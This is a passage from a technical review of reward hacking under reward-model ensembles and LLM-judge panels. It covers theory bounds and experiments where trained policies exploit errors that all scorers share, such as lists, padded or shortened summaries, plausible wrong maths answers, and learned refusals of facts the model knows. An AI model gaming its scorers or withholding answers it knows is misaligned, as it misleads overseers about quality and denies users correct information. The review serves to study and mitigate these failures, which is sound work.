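Picking the output with the highest score favours outputs whose scores have large positive errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

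Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this effect. Suppose a developer draws K outputs and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Its overstatement, the amount by which the score exceeds the quality, cannot be larger than the largest error among the K outputs. For any positive number t,

exp(t × expected largest error) ≤ expected sum of exp(t × error) ≤ K exp(t²V/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex and the largest error is one of the terms in the sum. The second step assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives an upper limit of ln K/t + tV/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln K/V), where it equals

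√(2V ln K).

The table applies the bound to K = 64 and v = 1. The bound is a worst case, so the last two columns show the average result when quality and errors are independent and normal, and quality has mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of 64 standard normal draws averages 2.34, so the winning score averages 2.34 × √(1 + V). A share V/(1 + V) of that is error and the rest is quality.

| Panel | V | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement | Average quality of the winner |
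|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 1.00 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Five scorers, r = 0.4 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Unlimited scorers, r = 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.82 | 0.79 | 1.98 |
| Five independent scorers | 0.20 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 2.14 |

Five independent scorers do better than any number of correlated ones. The five correlated scorers still clearly improve on a single scorer, since they pick a better winner and give it a more trustworthy score.

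The bound rises slowly with more search. Going from 64 outputs to 4,096 doubles ln K, which multiplies the bound by √2. For the five correlated scorers, the bound rises from 2.08 to 2.94, slightly above the bound for one scorer and 64 outputs. A developer who adds scorers and then searches many more outputs can therefore end up with scores as inflated as before.

Afrin and Shihab also show that the chosen output's quality is, on average, at most 2√(2V ln K) below the best available.

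These guarantees require the scores to be on a common scale and the scorers' errors to satisfy the tail condition jointly, which a measured variance cannot establish. The outputs must also come from a fixed distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the error still has mean zero and a light tail given the earlier outputs and scores. Reinforcement learning can break that condition because it moves the policy towards outputs that the scorers overrate.

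### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested their analysis on small models. They drew 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems from a language model with 360 million parameters and checked the final answers exactly. Five reward models scored the answers, three of them built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The researchers formed all 31 possible panels from these five and compared them on 120 problems they had kept aside.

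Averaging all five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often, on average, than a single one did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and this effect was much more certain. However, the five-model mean chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although 37% of them had at least one correct answer among the 32. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems, so these percentages are based on only a few successes.

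An earlier test used a separate Llama-based reward model as the measure of quality. With 32 outputs, moving from one scorer to four reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss relative to the best output fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. The four scorers were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because noise in the Llama-based model's scores looks like an error shared by the whole panel. The test also tried one panel of four, so the improvement may partly depend on which scorers it contained.

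A third test measured the largest error as the search covered more outputs. With one scorer, the error rose from 0.23 for two outputs to 1.16 for 32, while the bound rose from 0.99 to 2.22. Adding a second scorer lowered the error for 32 outputs only to 1.02. The bound held in every case but was too loose to predict the size of the error.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that replaces the tail condition with a known range of scores and an error variance estimated from labelled data. On the maths problems, with 80 labelled pairs of answers, this guarantee never improved on the limit that follows from the range of scores alone, in any of the 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of outputs. They estimate that an informative guarantee would need about 100,000 labelled pairs.

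### When more optimisation lowers quality

Overstatement makes a score less trustworthy, but it does not by itself make the output worse. In the table above, selection always raised quality. If quality and errors are independent and normal, the expected quality of an output rises by

var q / (var q + V)

for every extra point of score. For the panel of five correlated scorers, that is 0.66 points. The remaining 0.34 is inflation, so part of the search effort is wasted, but harder search still finds better outputs.

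Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If quality and error are jointly normal with covariance k, the gain in quality per point of score becomes

(var q + k) / (var q + V + 2k).

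The average change in quality per extra point of score is always positive when quality varies more than the error. It can turn negative when the error varies more and is large mainly for bad outputs. For example, if quality has variance 1, the error has variance V = 4, and their covariance is k = −1.5, quality falls by an average of a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring outputs goes to zero even while quality keeps rising. So if a scorer can no longer rank the best outputs, that does not necessarily mean reward hacking has occurred.

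The result is different when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed several cases in which quality lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the error. With exponentially distributed errors, quality rises at first and then stays flat as the score increases. With errors that follow a power law, quality rises, then falls to the average of unselected outputs. An extreme score can come from high quality or from one enormous error, and under a power law the enormous error is far more likely, so the highest-scoring outputs are of ordinary quality.

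Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for power-law errors, selecting on a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 can become counterproductive once a developer keeps less than the top 14% of candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about the top half.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy writes an output that is overrated by 1,000 points once in a billion times. A new policy that writes such outputs once in a thousand times gains one point of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Under a power law, outputs overrated by a million points might occur once in 10¹⁸ times. A policy that writes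 those once in a million times makes the same gain with an even smaller KL divergence. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 points would be so rare that a policy making it once in a thousand times would have a KL divergence of about 500.

Such policies exist in theory, but training does not necessarily find them, and available evidence suggests that reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores were close to normally distributed in most of their samples, although the larger model's scores for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the policy was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it in 1% of outputs would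 require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The study covered only two older models, and a stronger search might find worse cases.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should keep rising as selection gets stronger, yet experiments have repeatedly found that it eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality. In their simplest example, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only for outputs of middling quality. Only those outputs can be greatly overrated, so they nearly always get the highest scores, and stronger selection keeps picking them over better ones.

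Selecting for high scores does more harm when extreme errors are more common among bad outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail for worse outputs. Selecting for higher scores then lowers quality without limit. This problem can't be detected from the mean and variance of a scorer's error, even if they are measured separately for good and bad outputs.

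Reinforcement learning can also create a link between error and quality that did not exist in ordinary outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but to be overconfident far from their training data. Training can shift a policy's outputs to regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. A shared error that averaged zero over the original outputs then becomes a constant bonus for the new ones, and because all the models share it, it does not make their scores differ.

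Khalaf and colleagues list four ways quality can change as n grows in best-of-n sampling: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Their theorem allows at most one turning point, which seems too strong as a general claim because quality may go up and down several times as the score increases. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, which selected outputs scoring above a threshold, quality rose, fell and rose again. If there is a single peak, a developer can stop there, and Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds it. The algorithm needs examples with both a score and a measure of true quality, so it also depends on an anchor.

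### What a growing ensemble converges to

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy, rather than a single choice, changes as more reward models are added to the ensemble it optimises. The policy maximises the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty of strength λ, where the reward is the mean over the ensemble. Each reward model is drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated runs of one training procedure.

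As the number of reward models in the ensemble grows, the quality of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy optimised for the mean of all the reward models the source could produce. The bound on the remaining gap is proportional to one over the square root of the ensemble's size, so halving the bound takes four times as many models. The ensemble therefore converges to the policy a perfect reward model would give if this mean equals the true reward, but to one that exploits the bias if the mean is biased.

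Reward models drawn independently can still share errors. Models from separate training runs can each be a fair sample from a source that overrates long answers, and this common bias is the error c. Averaging brings the ensemble closer to q + c, which is the right target only if c is the same for all responses to a prompt.

The optimal policy also magnifies errors. Its probabilities scale with exp(score/λ), so an output overrated by one point becomes e^(1/λ) times as likely as it should be relative to the others. Weakening the penalty from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.1 raises that factor from 7.4 to about 22,000, which makes the same shared error far more damaging.

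The theorem gives a direction and a rate but not a useful number, because the constant in the bound can be as large as exp(2B/λ)/λ in the worst case, where B is the largest possible size of a reward. With B = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is nearly five billion. Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally. They also assume that training finds the best possible policy, but in their experiments with single reward models, reinforcement learning fell well short of that policy, while best-of-n sampling came close.

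### Mean, median, minimum and penalised mean

The mean is one way to combine scores. The median ignores extreme scores, and the minimum uses the lowest score. A penalised mean subtracts an amount that grows with disagreement between scorers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract a multiple of the variance between scorers, while Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation.

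Under all these rules, if every score for an output rises by one point, so does the result. Since each score is q + c + u, the result is always q + c plus a term that depends only on the scorers' individual errors, u. The rules differ only in how they treat u, and none of them can remove c, the error that all the scorers share.

The following made-up scores from five scorers show the differences. The first answer is good, and the other two are bad.

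| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Overrated by one scorer | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 13 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Overrated by all | 2.2 from each | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The mean selects the answer that one scorer greatly overrated. The minimum and the penalised mean avoid this mistake but select the answer that all five overrated, because disagreement between scorers lowers both values. The median selects the good answer here, but would also fail if the shared error were half a point larger.

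Coste and colleagues recommend the minimum and the penalised mean because both are cautious. The minimum keeps an output from benefiting from an overestimate as long as at least one scorer does not overrate it. If all the scorers share the error and overrate the output, the minimum is too high as well.

When own errors are independent and normal, the more cautious median and minimum reduce their variance less than the mean does. With five scorers, the own-error variance is 0.20 times that of one scorer for the mean, 0.29 times for the median and 0.45 times for the minimum. In the example with v = 1 and r = 0.4, V would be 0.52 for the mean, 0.57 for the median and 0.67 for the minimum.

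When scorers' own errors are heavy-tailed, the median limits extreme errors better than the mean. Suppose the chance that a scorer overrates an output by more than t points falls as 1/t³. The mean of five scorers is too high by more than t mainly when a single scorer overrates the output by more than 5t. Extreme errors are therefore 25 times rarer than with one scorer, but their chance still falls only as 1/t³. The median is too high by more than t only if at least three scorers are, and the chance of that falls as 1/t⁹.

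The experimental results are mixed in a way that fits this analysis. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between the rules, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum generally worse. The cautious rules did slightly better for their smaller reward models on one summarisation task, where the scorers' individual errors may have been larger. When Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, best-of-n sampling with the mean eventually lowered quality, and the two cautious rules prevented this. Wrong labels could plausibly cause large individual errors, since each reward model may fit them differently.

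In Afrin and Shihab's maths test, the plain mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum and the penalised mean each did so for 10.8%, and CARE did so for 9.2%. None of the differences from the plain mean was reliable, but the other three rules all overestimated the quality of their chosen answers more than the plain mean did.

Unequal weights can help when only some members of a panel share a flaw. A developer who knows how the scorers' errors vary together can choose the weights that minimise V, which gives more influence to a scorer without the flaw. In the maths test, such weights also reached 10.8%, with no more overstatement than the plain mean. But the developer has to estimate the weights from errors rather than scores, and so needs an anchor. Weights based on agreement alone could instead favour the scorers that share the flaw.

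## Experiments that optimise against several scorers

Several groups have optimised a policy against a panel of scorers and then measured the quality of its outputs separately. The first results suggested that using a panel nearly eliminates over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls. Later experiments found flaws that whole panels rewarded, including one that the usual performance measures did not reveal.

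### Early success with synthetic preferences

Having people rate a policy's outputs throughout training would be expensive, so in 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons that smaller reward models learn from, and later rates the quality of the outputs those models select.

Coste and colleagues used this method to test ensembles of five reward models. In the main experiments, each reward model had 44 million parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. The five reward models started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the initial values of the layer that produces the score and in the order of the training data.

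The ensembles still helped a great deal in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which allows a KL divergence of about 8.4. With correct labels, none of the ensembles over-optimised, and their final quality was up to 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gain reached about 75%, but only the minimum and the penalised mean avoided over-optimisation.

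Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, and quality fell considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. The policy trained on the mean was probably exploiting errors of individual models, since an error that all five shared would not have driven their scores apart. The cautious rules appear to have prevented this kind of exploitation.

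*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) repeated the test with other models. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. An ensemble of three reward models curbed the fall, and so did one reward model with three separate scoring layers. The two reached similar quality even though the three layers shared the rest of the network, so very little diversity was enough to remove the errors that mattered in this test.

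However, the synthetic method leaves out errors in human judgement, an important source of shared error. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, and the mislabelling that Coste and colleagues added was random, so it did not favour long answers or any other feature. If the gold model had a bias towards long answers, the experiment would have counted that bias as quality. The small reward models could still share errors that came from their base model or their size.

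### Human preferences and separately pretrained reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people and varied the reward models more systematically. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in the random seed, which set their starting parameters and the sample of text they learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles.

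On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For the Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in which of many outputs they scored highest. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest reward models scored the same one highest 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 40% if they did not.

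A reward model also gave inflated scores to the summaries it selected. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, its score for the winner was 2.21 points above its average for a single summary. That gain was 89% as large under other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large under models from different runs. The 24% shortfall is a rough measure of the selecting model's own error, but the remaining 76% is not necessarily a gain in quality, because all the reward models had learned from the same human comparisons.

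The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, either from five pretraining runs or fine-tuned separately from one run. They used a larger reward model to compare the selected outputs with ordinary outputs of the same policy. The table gives the win rates for the largest reward models, using the mean score.

| Scorer used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
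|---|---|---|
| Five reward models, pretrained separately | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five reward models, fine-tuned separately | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |

For the summaries, ensembles of separately pretrained reward models cut the share of losses from 14.7% to 10.0%. Separate fine-tuning achieved less than half that improvement. An LLM judge not trained on these comparisons also favoured the ensembles over single reward models.

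The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. The next table shows the evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries as the KL penalty weakened. All the ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| Size of each reward model | λ | Single | Five fine-tuned separately | Five pretrained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
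| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 220 million | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With reward models of 770 million parameters, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered quality for single reward models and for the separately fine-tuned ensemble, but raised it for the separately pretrained ensemble. At 220 million, it lowered quality in all three cases, though least for the separately pretrained ensemble. With the largest reward models, quality was still rising in all three cases at the weakest penalty. Diversity therefore delayed over-optimisation, as did larger reward models.

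Ensembles gained little on the factual summaries, and how their members differed hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Exploits that the ensemble rewarded

A higher average score from the evaluator does not rule out reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore looked for changes in the trained policies' outputs that went far beyond anything in the preference data. They found five such changes, using the 770-million-parameter reward models and separately pretrained ensembles.

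The share of the assistant's replies written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the preference data. The ensemble's policy wrote summaries of the Reddit posts that were twice as long as before, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length. Summaries of the news articles became shorter and left out more of the numbers.

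An ensemble can reward an exploit that only some of its members share. Lists became this common under three of the five individual reward models and also under the mean of all five, so the other two models did not outweigh the error the three shared.

Eisenstein and colleagues used automatic evaluators, so they did not measure how much people disliked these outputs. The lists are the least clearly a failure, since readers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests favoured lists about as much as reward models did. The news summaries are a clearer failure, because a summary can avoid factual mistakes by containing very little information.

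These reward models agreed on the exploits even though they had disagreed about many outputs that one of them selected. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that all the models extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. For example, people had preferred slightly longer summaries, so each model could learn that extra length is a small advantage. The comparisons contained few summaries as long as the ones the policy later wrote, so they gave little evidence of where that advantage ends. All five models could then keep raising the score with length, and their agreement would look like certainty.

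Optimising the mean of the five scores also steers the policy towards features that all the members wrongly reward. A feature that raises all five scores raises the mean five times as much as one that raises a single member's score by the same amount.

This explanation fits length and copying, which the preference data slightly favoured. It fits lists less well, since they were no more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones. The five pretraining runs used the same text, which may have given the models a shared bias towards lists, but the study did not test this.

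### Panels of judges from different developers

Separately pretrained T5 models still have the same architecture and are trained on the same kind of text. More recent experiments combined LLM judges from different developers and checked the results against exact answers.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

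The researchers then used four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging their rewards smoothed the reward during training, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run. The policy had found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary average would provide, because averaging logarithms gives a dissenting judge extra influence. One firmly sceptical judge could have made a wrong solution unattractive. If three judges put the probability of "yes" at 90% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 29%.

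Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers to some of the training problems, which helped more than adding three evaluators had. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far such errors carry over to other judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds of this self-play, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but about 20% were correct, the same as before.

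Judges that had played no part in the training then graded the answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each accepted.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Averaged over all three, unanimous acceptance of wrong answers rose from 44% to 65%.

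The rates also show why dependence between judges is a poor measure of the damage. Before self-play, judges with these error rates would have unanimously accepted 24% of the wrong answers if their errors were independent. They actually accepted 44%, which is 1.8 times as high. After self-play, the rate under independence would be 47%, and the actual rate was 55%, only 1.2 times as high. The judges' errors looked closer to independent, yet the panel accepted more wrong answers because optimisation had raised every judge's error rate.

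Using the panel itself as the reward did not help. Zhou trained the policy to win acceptance from all three judges, the strictest possible rule. Accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Zhou offers a mathematical account of this failure. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. Then a majority vote, a unanimous vote or any other rule in which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer will also accept more wrong answers as those answers look more plausible. The conclusion depends on the judges sharing this response, because a judge that works out the answer for itself can reject a plausible answer that the others accept.

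The experiments support that exception. Zhou required the Qwen judge to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the displayed one, and to accept only a match. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer but not required to commit to it first. But committing first helps only a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it slightly worsened the results of a small judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

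Shared errors also occur before any optimisation. Zhou had a small Qwen model write programs and ran them against hidden tests. Three judges, two from the Qwen family and one Gemma model, unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Requiring all three to agree still helped, since the strictest judge alone accepted 26%. The samples were small, with only about 70 wrong programs in each of the three runs.

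In the maths experiment, Zhou kept the policy's accuracy low, by stopping it from reasoning at length, to leave room for a large gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy. A judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers, so this gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the policy could reason and got 84% of the problems right, the gap after self-play was less than 9 points. With a Gemma model as policy and judge, reward hacking occurred in only three of five runs.

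Exploits also transfer unevenly between judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), outputs that exploited two Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, but outputs that exploited a weaker Qwen judge hardly did.

### Twelve verdicts that decided a category

The errors described so far led scorers to overrate bad outputs, but scorers can also share a tendency to underrate good ones. The most detailed causal evidence on shared errors concerns underrating. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs with two student models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The students answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" half a point, so answering was worthwhile only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

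The graders included an answer key and five LLM judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, each of which estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 50%, the judges rewarded many wrong answers, and the students learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. One judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% probability of being correct.

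At this setting, the judges rejected right answers about former states, such as Yugoslavia, far more often than right answers about present-day ones. To test how this affected the students, Yue and Vance asked them for the capitals of 270 former and 65 present-day states that had not come up in training. Before training, Llama had correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states. After training with one of four judges, it refused to name 89–98% of these, but only 1–6% of the present-day capitals it had correctly named before. Qwen refused to name 53–82% of the former capitals it had correctly named before. With the answer key as grader, the students refused at most 2%.

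The students could still produce most of the answers they had withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama students gave the right capital for 95% of the former states they had refused to answer about, and the Qwen students for 90%.

Strict grading alone could have caused part of the loss. Some students had a grader that rejected right answers at random, and they said "I don't know" equally often. Among these, the Llama students refused 50% of the questions about former capitals and the Qwen students refused 19%. To isolate the effect of the judges' particular rejections, Yue and Vance copied one judge's verdicts into a fixed list and trained students on it. The 750 training questions included twelve about former capitals that the student had answered correctly, and the researchers changed only the verdicts on those twelve.

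| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, but the effect is large, and four rejections were enough to make Llama refuse most of the category. The effect also appeared with a lenient grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

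The usual performance measures would not have revealed the loss. In the lenient experiment, the students that gave up the category said "I don't know" to 6% of ordinary test questions, and those that kept it did so for 8%. Their total rewards, measured by the answer key, differed by less than 3 points out of 100. The strict judges' students also looked normal on average, refusing 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejections. The judges had changed which questions the students refused, which an overall rate does not show.

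Llama also became more extreme than its judges. One judge rejected 84% of the former capitals that Llama answered correctly, but only 46% of the present-day capitals. The students trained with it refused 89% and 5%, so the judge's tendency became nearly a rule. The same happened with all four judges at the strictest setting. Qwen mostly refused fewer former capitals than its judge rejected, but it still refused 31–58% of those the judge would have accepted. Training can also shrink an error. At the lenient setting, the same judge rejected 44% of Llama's answers about former states, and the students trained with it refused only 7%.

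### Why the jury did not help

Yue and Vance also trained students on a majority vote of all five judges. This jury told right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge. For Qwen's answers, it had a 96% chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one, compared with 90–94% for the single judges. Yet at the strictest setting, the jury's students refused 85% of the former capitals for Qwen and 95% for Llama, about as many as the single judges' students did.

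The judges' rejections overlapped too much for the vote to correct them. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The jury rejected eleven of the twelve former capitals in Qwen's training data and ten of the twelve in Llama's.

Part of the problem was the strict threshold. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any grader that accepts only 35% must reject more than half of the right ones. The judges' shared error then determined which right answers the jury rejected. Yue and Vance also examined a looser jury, which rewarded about as many wrong answers as single judges did at a medium threshold. It rejected two of the twelve capitals for Qwen and four for Llama, while the single judges rejected four to eight. This jury might have preserved more of the category, but nobody trained a student on it.

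A more capable judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided the error. The students it trained never refused to name a capital they had known. Students rewarded for agreeing with their own earlier answers refused to name only about a tenth of the capitals they had known.

The study also gives a reason to worry more about shared errors than about individual ones. When a single judge rewarded particular wrong answers, the student mostly memorised them for those questions, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. That figure comes from comparing each judge with the others, which removes whatever they share. When Yue and Vance instead compared the judges with graders that made random errors, which keeps the shared part in, 26% carried over. The form of the answer and the kind of question explained most of the shared part. A student can recognise both in a new question, but it cannot apply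 a mistake about one particular fact there.

Cautious rules could make this type of error worse, because under a minimum rule a good output fails if just one scorer rates it low. A jury that required all five judges to accept would reject even more of the former capitals, unless the developer loosened each judge's threshold.

These results come from short factual questions and fairly small student models. Yue and Vance found one other category that the students lost in the same way, questions about which country a place is in. But in a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories, so the effect may not extend to open-ended writing.

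### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Panel | Optimisation | Check on quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Five reward models from one base model | Best of up to 12,500, reinforcement learning | The model that labelled the training data | Cautious rules with a small KL penalty prevent over-optimisation |
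| Eisenstein and colleagues | Five reward models, pretrained or fine-tuned separately | Best of up to 64, reinforcement learning | A larger reward model, an LLM judge, counts of features | Better outputs, but common exploits remain |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Four LLMs from different families | Long reinforcement learning | Exact answers | Early gains, then collapse |
| Zhou | Three judges from different families | Two rounds of preference training | Exact answers | More wrong answers accepted unanimously |
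| Yue and Vance | Five judges from different families | Short reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Answer key, audit and a test by category | Same lost category as with single judges |

Diversity clearly matters within Eisenstein and colleagues' study, where panels of separately pretrained models did better with everything else equal. But it cannot explain the differences between studies, because Coste and colleagues had the most closely related panel and the best results, while the panels of judges from different families failed. Varying one feature of the scorers only removes errors that depend on that feature. Different fine-tuning seeds can cancel the effects of random labelling mistakes, but judges from five companies may all give lower scores to an unfamiliar capital. Combining different kinds of scorer also has limits. Hong and colleagues' image generator still drew broken structures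 when they rewarded it with both a preference model and an object detector.

Stronger optimisation exposed more shared error within individual studies. Rentschler and Roberts would have reported a success if they had stopped early. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern with single judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. By the end of training, every policy showed severe reward hacking according to a separate, much larger judge. Training against bigger judges delayed the hacking and raised peak quality. A KL penalty did not prevent the hacking.

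The type of optimisation may matter as much as its strength. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n sampling allowed a KL divergence of 8.4, compared with 3.2 for Eisenstein and colleagues' largest search, yet it caused no over-optimisation with the cautious rules. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the starting policy writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare format the usual one. Eisenstein and colleagues found their exploits in policies trained with reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab's maths test also fits this explanation, as averaging five reward models improved the choice among 32 answers from a fixed policy.

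A KL penalty offers little protection if the error affects few prompts. Yue and Vance used one throughout, and their students still stopped answering questions about former capitals. The penalty applies to the average change in the policy, so a student can stop answering one narrow kind of question without changing that average much.

The choice of evaluator probably explains much of the remaining difference. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator had also produced the labels, so anything the reward models correctly learned from it counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, and the researchers found the exploits only by counting lists, copied passages and missing numbers. Exact answers exposed the failures in the two maths experiments. But even with an exact answer key, Yue and Vance would have missed the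 loss of the former capitals if they had looked only at averages over all questions.

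## What a high rank across many scorers shows

A developer who suspects reward hacking can grade the trained policy's outputs with a scorer that was not used in training. If the outputs still rank highly, the policy has learned more than the quirks of one reward model, but it may have learned an error that the new scorer shares. For example, the flawed but attractive face that four image scorers preferred to a cleaner one would have passed this check with any of them.

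The earlier calculation for averages also shows how much the check can miss. As before, quality and each scorer's error both have variance 1, and any two scorers' errors correlate at 0.4. The developer keeps the best of 64 outputs, then rates it with a new scorer that has the same shared error as the others plus an unrelated error of its own.

| Output chosen by | Quality | Shared error | Own error | Winning score | New scorer's score |
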